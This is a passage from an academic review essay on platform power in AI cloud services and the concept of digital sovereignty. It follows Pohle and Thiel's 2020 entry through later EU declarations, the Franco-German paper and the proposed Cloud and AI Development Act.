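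In their introduction, they object to "one-sided, monolithic" accounts in which platform companies appear simply as all-powerful, and propose studying relations of dependence instead. On this view, power arises between unequal parties and changes with their situation, rather than being something a company possesses. A small platform has to keep all its users and suppliers content because they can leave, while a very large one can set rules that favour itself and the groups it values most.

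This is a change of emphasis from 2019, when the entry described platform operators as "fully in charge" of a platform's technical and economic development. Apple's dealings with the Commission suggest that the later view is the better one, at least where a regulator is willing to act. Two articles in the special issue support it as well:

- Eliska Drapalova and Kai Wegrich compared almost a hundred mostly local regulations on ride-hailing and apartment-sharing in Europe. They found that companies such as Uber and Airbnb disrupted local rules less than people commonly assume, and that their influence on those rules declined between 2019 and 2022.
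- Niels van Doorn followed delivery workers and cleaners in Amsterdam, Berlin and New York. How exposed they were to a platform's power depended partly on their family ties, their income and their daily responsibilities, and not only on the app.

In the introduction, the authors cite the entry for the argument that disciplines should work together, but they take their working definition of a platform from a 2021 book that Poell and Nieborg wrote with Duffy.

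The special issue also extended the discussion to artificial intelligence. In *Platform power in AI*, Luitse (2024) studied the cloud services of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which rent out the computing power and tools that other organisations use to build AI. Luitse used material from January 2017 to April 2021, including archived product pages, company blogs and press releases, and concluded that the three companies gain power through vertical integration, complementary innovation and "the power of abstraction". Vertical integration means owning successive layers of the system, from the hardware to the finished service. Abstraction, in computing, means hiding complicated machinery behind a simple interface, which saves customers a lot of work but leaves them knowing less about what they depend on. The study period ends before the boom that followed ChatGPT, so the paper explains how the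 three companies got into position for that boom but not what they have done since.

Helmond has also extended the original term to this field, in *The platformisation of artificial intelligence and the persistence of platform power*. Cecilia Rikap's book *The Rulers*, reviewed in Jacobin's *The Cloud Cartel Has Created a Global Rentier Economy* (2026), instead describes the same three companies, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as "cloud hegemons" to which nearly all other firms pay "intellectual rents". Rikap also starts from dependence, but the conclusion that three companies rule modern capitalism is close to the monolithic accounts that Nieborg and colleagues wanted to move away from.

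Tan and Thelen (2025) argue in *Cloud Capitalism and the AI Transition* that the cloud business grew out of the platform model but now differs from it. The typical platform company owned little and dominated its partners, as Uber does with drivers who bring their own cars. Cloud companies own a great deal, including enormous data centres, and collaborate more with partner firms. The 2019 definition could probably still cover them, because it does not mention how much a platform owns. But if Tan and Thelen are right, anyone who attributes the cloud companies' position in AI mainly to two-sided markets and network effects will underrate the companies' investment in buildings and chips.

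## Digital sovereignty: the 2020 entry and the European debate since

European companies and public offices depend heavily on American cloud services, and this dependence is one of the main concerns behind European politicians' calls for digital sovereignty. Politicians used the phrase well before the concept series took it up. In July 2020 Germany began its six-month presidency of the Council of the European Union and announced that digital sovereignty would be a "leitmotiv of European digital policy". Pohle and Thiel (2020) quote this announcement in the first sentence of their entry, *Digital sovereignty*, which appeared on 17 December, two weeks before the presidency ended.

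Platformisation started as a researchers' term that lawmakers never adopted, whereas politicians took up digital sovereignty before researchers did. Pohle and Thiel found the term throughout policy documents but could list only a small number of academic studies of it, including several of their own.

### How sovereignty came back

Sovereignty is the power of a governing body to rule itself without outside interference. The sixteenth-century French philosopher Jean Bodin saw it as the ruler's authority to make final decisions. Jean-Jacques Rousseau later transferred it to the people. Today it means both a state's independence from other states and its supreme power within its own territory. The link to territory made the internet look like a problem. A German court can stop a printer in Cologne from printing a leaflet, but it has much less power over a website run from another continent.

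One of the two challenges to sovereignty online that Pohle and Thiel describe is *cyber exceptionalism*, the belief that the digital world differs so much from the physical one that states cannot or should not govern it. Its most famous statement is John Perry Barlow's 1996 "Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace". Supporters of cyber exceptionalism argued that networks cross too many jurisdictions, that legislation is too slow, and that people online can easily escape liability. The argument became much less persuasive as the internet grew more commercial. Companies built closed services in which they could observe and steer what users did, and this gave governments more points at which to intervene.

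The other challenge is *multi-stakeholder governance*, in which engineers, companies, civil society groups and governments agree on rules for the internet. Governments take part but do not have the last word. Pohle and Thiel expect this model to survive only as a parallel arrangement for non-binding coordination. In *From multistakeholderism to digital sovereignty*, Pohle and Santaniello (2024) add that even democracies that support the model have since adopted measures often at odds with it.

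The entry gives two reasons why sovereignty returned. The first is the power of companies that own the infrastructure of markets and public debate and are hard to hold to account through traditional politics. The second is Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosure of mass surveillance by US and allied intelligence services. Pohle and Thiel find it slightly paradoxical that many governments responded by seeking more national control over communications and data, when they could have concluded that nobody should hold so much power over communications.

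### Three kinds of claim

Pohle and Thiel sort claims to digital sovereignty by whose self-determination they are about.

The most prominent kind concerns the state, which should be able to make decisions about its own digital infrastructure and keep it secure. China was the first country to develop such a doctrine, and Russia and others adapted it. The entry's European example is *Schengen routing*, a proposal by Deutsche Telekom, Germany's largest internet provider, to keep traffic between places in Europe on European routes. It is named after the passport-free travel area. Without such a rule, an email from Munich to Hamburg may pass through exchange points outside Europe, where foreign agencies can read it. The proposal was widely debated but didn't get enough political support.

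The second kind of claim concerns the economy and its dependence on foreign suppliers. An example is Gaia-X, which France and Germany announced in 2019. It was meant to connect small and medium-sized European cloud providers through a shared standard, so that together they could offer an alternative to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Gaia-X had not started when the entry came out, but critics were already calling it too ambitious and too much of a state project.

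The third kind is about individuals as citizens, employees and consumers, and is particularly common in Germany. Its supporters want people to use technology knowingly and independently. They propose measures such as encryption, data protection and, above all, digital literacy. Germany's research ministry, for instance, set up a fund based on the idea that literacy includes critical awareness of what happens to one's own data. Activists go further and want people to take control of their technology through free software.

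The three kinds of claim overlap. Schengen routing was a security proposal, but it came from a company that sells network services. Pohle and Thiel note that governments often cite the threat of foreign spying to justify *data localisation*, the requirement to keep data within a country, when they may also want easier access for their own police or more revenue for local providers.

The claims also conflict. Encryption protects a person's messages from foreign agencies, but also from the police at home. A European advertising company that takes business from Google makes the economy more independent, but it may track users just as closely as before. The entry warns that talk of protecting consumers can hide measures that mainly serve security or business and leave people with fewer rights.

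In a footnote, Pohle and Thiel say that they keep to the traditional political meaning of sovereignty, because broader uses tend to equate it with autonomy and lose sight of control and legitimation. But the third category in their classification does the same, as they more or less acknowledge when they call it a departure from the state-centred meaning. The category belongs in a survey of how people use the term, but that doesn't settle whether it describes a form of sovereignty.

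### Sovereignty as a discursive practice

The entry's main thesis is that digital sovereignty is a discursive practice more than a legal or organisational concept. A legal concept has conditions that a court can check. When a minister says that schools need "sovereign" software, the word gives a reason to act and attracts allies, even if nobody has defined what makes software sovereign. In *The European Strive for Digital Sovereignty*, Pohle reports that many scholars see this vagueness as part of the term's appeal. An interior minister worried about espionage, a cloud company looking for customers and a privacy campaigner can all support digital sovereignty without agreeing on much else.

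Pohle and Thiel end by warning that strengthening digital sovereignty often means building "infrastructures of control and (possible) manipulation". It is therefore not enough to put large companies under the authority of a democratic state, because someone also has to hold the state to account. They call for procedures that would open sovereign power to public scrutiny, but do not say what these might be. This is the entry's biggest gap, because a reader who accepts the warning learns little about what to do next.

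Falkner, Heidebrecht and colleagues (2024), in *Digital sovereignty – Rhetoric and reality*, examined whether the "discursive practice" of digital sovereignty comes with real changes in policy. Contributors to their special issue found a move towards more control in all nine areas of EU digital policy they studied, but a matching shift towards the language of sovereignty in only some. Falkner and colleagues attribute the difference to the trade-offs politicians face, since the word may help them in one country or policy area and hurt them in another.

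This result counts against the view that digital sovereignty is only talk. It counts less against the entry, which describes concrete measures such as localisation rules and research funding, and calls digital sovereignty "deeply invasive", which talk alone would hardly be. But Pohle and Thiel made it easy to misread the entry as dismissing digital sovereignty as talk. They write that claims to it usually express aspirations and do not refer to existing instruments, and of their two big European examples, one had failed and the other had not begun.

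They analysed selected policy documents that used "digital sovereignty" or similar terms, so they could not have found policies that increase state control without using such terms. According to later work by Falkner and colleagues, there are quite a few of these policies.

Researchers disagree on how common the term "digital sovereignty" is. Falkner and colleagues call it ubiquitous in Europe. Wenzelburger and König (2025), in *Sending Signals or Building Bridges*, compared speeches by senior Commission officials and members of the European Parliament and found that neither group mentioned it very often or tied it closely to specific policy ideas. They think it serves mainly as a common denominator that different people in EU decision-making can relate to. That fits the entry's thesis well, though the comparison covers only speeches, and the term has since become more prominent.

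Francesca Musiani's *Reassessing "infrastructuring digital sovereignty"* (2025) takes a different approach, treating digital sovereignty as a set of practices embedded in infrastructure. A researcher taking this view would study how engineers route data or where a ministry stores its files, as well as what ministers say about digital sovereignty. The two approaches seem compatible to me, and Musiani's would catch some of what a reading of policy documents misses.

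### What became of Gaia-X

Gaia-X was still active in June 2026, when it welcomed a proposed EU law on cloud computing and asked for a "practical trusted path" to sovereignty, in a statement reproduced in Daily Squib's *Gaia-X Welcomes the EU Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). But it has not ended Europe's dependence on the large American providers. Gineikyte-Kanclere, Eggert and Skiotyte (2025), in *European Software and Cyber Dependencies*, a study for the European Parliament, found that US firms dominated all major layers of software and that Europe still relied heavily on foreign cloud services.

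Gaia-X also invited American technology companies to take part. Mauro Santaniello's *Attributes of Digital Sovereignty* (2025) lists "hypocrisy" among five attributes of sovereignty claims. According to a blog's summary of the paper, antolloveras's *Sovereign systems for unstable times* (2026), Gaia-X is one of the examples. The charge is fair if the project was meant to create a European alternative. But if it was meant to create a common standard that lets customers change providers, excluding the companies that most customers already use would have made little sense. Gaia-X's supporters promised both, and the vagueness of the term "sovereignty" made that easier.

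### Arguments over the goal itself

In "Against Sovereignty in Cyberspace", a 2020 article cited in the entry, the American scholar Milton Mueller rejects sovereignty as a goal for cyberspace. Mueller argues that sovereignty means exclusive control over a territory, while the internet's protocols connect networks regardless of borders. Mueller would rather treat cyberspace as a global commons, somewhat like the high seas. The entry also reports a related fear that national controls will split the internet into national segments.

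This objection is strong against Schengen routing and data localisation, which tie data to territory, but much weaker against the other kinds of claim. Teaching people to encrypt their messages does not divide the internet, and a shared standard for cloud providers could make data easier to move.

Huw Roberts and colleagues took a more favourable view in Internet Policy Review in 2021. They analysed EU statements and policies, and treated stronger digital sovereignty as a way to safeguard European values. A few months earlier, Pohle and Thiel had cautioned against equating sovereignty with defending liberal and democratic values. The disagreement is largely about how far to trust the institutions that would gain control. For example, a system for removing foreign disinformation may protect an election but later help a less scrupulous government silence its critics.

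Pohle returned to the term in *Unthinking Digital Sovereignty* (Pohle, Nanni and Santaniello, 2025), the introduction to a special issue of the journal Policy & Internet. By then the term was "the political buzzword of the hour". The introduction dates its growing popularity to 2016, when Donald Trump first won the US presidency, the EU adopted its General Data Protection Regulation and China passed its Cybersecurity Law. The special issue also covers India, South Africa, Uganda and Indigenous communities. Including Indigenous communities corrects an omission in the 2020 entry, which mentioned their claims only in a footnote, as one of the broader uses of the term it set aside.

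### The official texts of 2025 and 2026

Germany and France held a summit on European digital sovereignty in Berlin on 18 November 2025. All EU member states signed the non-binding *Declaration for European Digital Sovereignty* (2025) there, which had begun as an Austrian initiative. In it, they define digital sovereignty first as their own ability to regulate digital infrastructure, data and technologies. They then extend it to the ability of "individuals, businesses and institutions" to act independently, so the definition covers all three of the entry's categories.

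Seven months later, France and Germany's *Franco-German Joint Paper on Digital Sovereignty* (2026) tried to make the concept "as operational as possible". The paper is also non-binding, but breaks sovereignty down into six dimensions with criteria for each. The claims in the two texts sort as follows:

- On state autonomy, the signatories in Berlin want to protect Europe's most sensitive data from foreign laws and interference. France and Germany add critical infrastructure under domestic control, and legal and technical limits on foreign access to data.
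- On economic autonomy, the declaration calls for private investment, work on chips, cloud services and AI, and public purchasing that supports European suppliers. The joint paper proposes indicators such as where a company employs people and does its research.
- On individual self-determination, the declaration recommends digital skills and media literacy. France and Germany name the EU, states, administrations and private organisations in their definition, but not individuals. They put citizens' digital literacy last in a list of economic indicators, though they also want users and workers' representatives to have a say when employers introduce new technology.

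The individual has a place in both texts, but mostly as someone who needs training. The declaration does not mention privacy, encryption or fundamental rights. Within weeks, Verfassungsblog's *EU's Digital Sovereignty and the Rights-Based Imperative* (2025) criticised the neglect of rights. The joint paper does call for privacy-enhancing technologies for the most sensitive data, but it also calls for the "legal and technical preconditions" for investigating cybercriminals and state-sponsored attackers. It does not specify whether these preconditions would include access to encrypted messages. If they did, the joint paper would itself contain the conflict between state and individual that the entry describes.

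The declaration also contains an explicit disagreement over wording. Its signatories promise to strengthen digital sovereignty "in an open manner", but according to a footnote, the hosts, France and Germany, wanted to apply the word "open" to the digital ecosystem instead. The wording probably mattered politically, since diplomats would otherwise have had little reason to add the footnote.

The European Parliament followed on 22 January 2026 with a resolution on technological sovereignty, which it adopted by 471 votes to 68, with 71 abstentions. According to the Parliament's summary, *European technological sovereignty and digital infrastructure*, members were chiefly concerned about dependence on foreign companies. In February, the Atlantic Council's *Digital sovereignty* (2026) found that the term still had no clear definition, although policymakers had begun to put the idea into practice.

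### Sovereignty as a requirement for cloud services

The most concrete attempt so far is the Cloud and AI Development Act, which the European Commission proposed on 3 June 2026. According to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), the act is meant to increase Europe's computing capacity and reduce its dependence on foreign cloud and AI providers. For cloud services that public bodies buy, the Commission wants four "assurance levels" of sovereignty, with stricter conditions at higher levels.

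If the EU adopts the proposal, the entry's thesis will need amending, because sovereignty would then have legal conditions and officials could check whether a cloud service meets them. The political argument over where to set the levels has already started and would continue. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, called the proposal discriminatory and likely to fragment the market in Peters's *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (2026).

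Warso and Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, make nearly the opposite complaint. They expect the law to preserve the status quo:

- About 70% of public sector activities would stay at the lowest level, because the higher ones apply only to activities that help preserve public order.
- The second level would still leave room for "sovereign cloud" arrangements with the big American companies.
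- The third level generally rules out control from outside the EU, but the Commission could make exceptions for "associated" countries.
- The assessment covers dependence on foreign software but leaves out hardware.

Warso and Irion make two other points that bear on the entry. The first is that the proposal limits how foreign firms may use some data from cloud services to train AI, but does not expressly stop a provider from training on its customers' data within the EU. Other laws, such as the General Data Protection Regulation, would still apply to personal data. Still, the drafters seem to have worried more about foreign firms than about protecting customers. The second is that an independent board, rather than the Commission, should ensure consistent application across the EU. Such a board is the kind of accountability procedure that Pohle and Thiel asked for but did not describe.

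The act was still under negotiation in November 2026. Members of the Parliament wanted it to give Europe more control over essential technologies and help European industry grow, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026). Both aims fall under the entry's first two categories.

### Where the entry itself has been used

Pohle and Thiel (2021) republished the entry as a chapter in the book *Practicing Sovereignty*, and a Spanish version, "Soberanía digital", followed in 2022.

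At least one official European document cites the 2020 entry. *Open but Not Powerless* is a policy brief from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, dated 16 December 2025. It cites the entry, together with an article by Stéphane Couture and Sophie Toupin, for the point that people understand digital sovereignty in too many different ways. It also acknowledges feedback from Pohle. The brief proposes its own definition, the EU's capacity for "strategic independence in the digital domain" while it stays open to global networks, and divides it into four layers: governance, infrastructure, markets and people.

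These layers resemble the entry's categories, with the state's part split in two, but the brief does not present them as an adaptation of the entry. Pohle and Thiel wanted to show how many things the term can mean, whereas the Commission's researchers used that finding to argue for settling on one meaning.

The brief containing this definition has a disclaimer that its opinions are the authors' own and not the official position of the Joint Research Centre. Eleven months later, however, the Parliament's briefing for members on the cloud law quoted the definition and attributed it to the Joint Research Centre.
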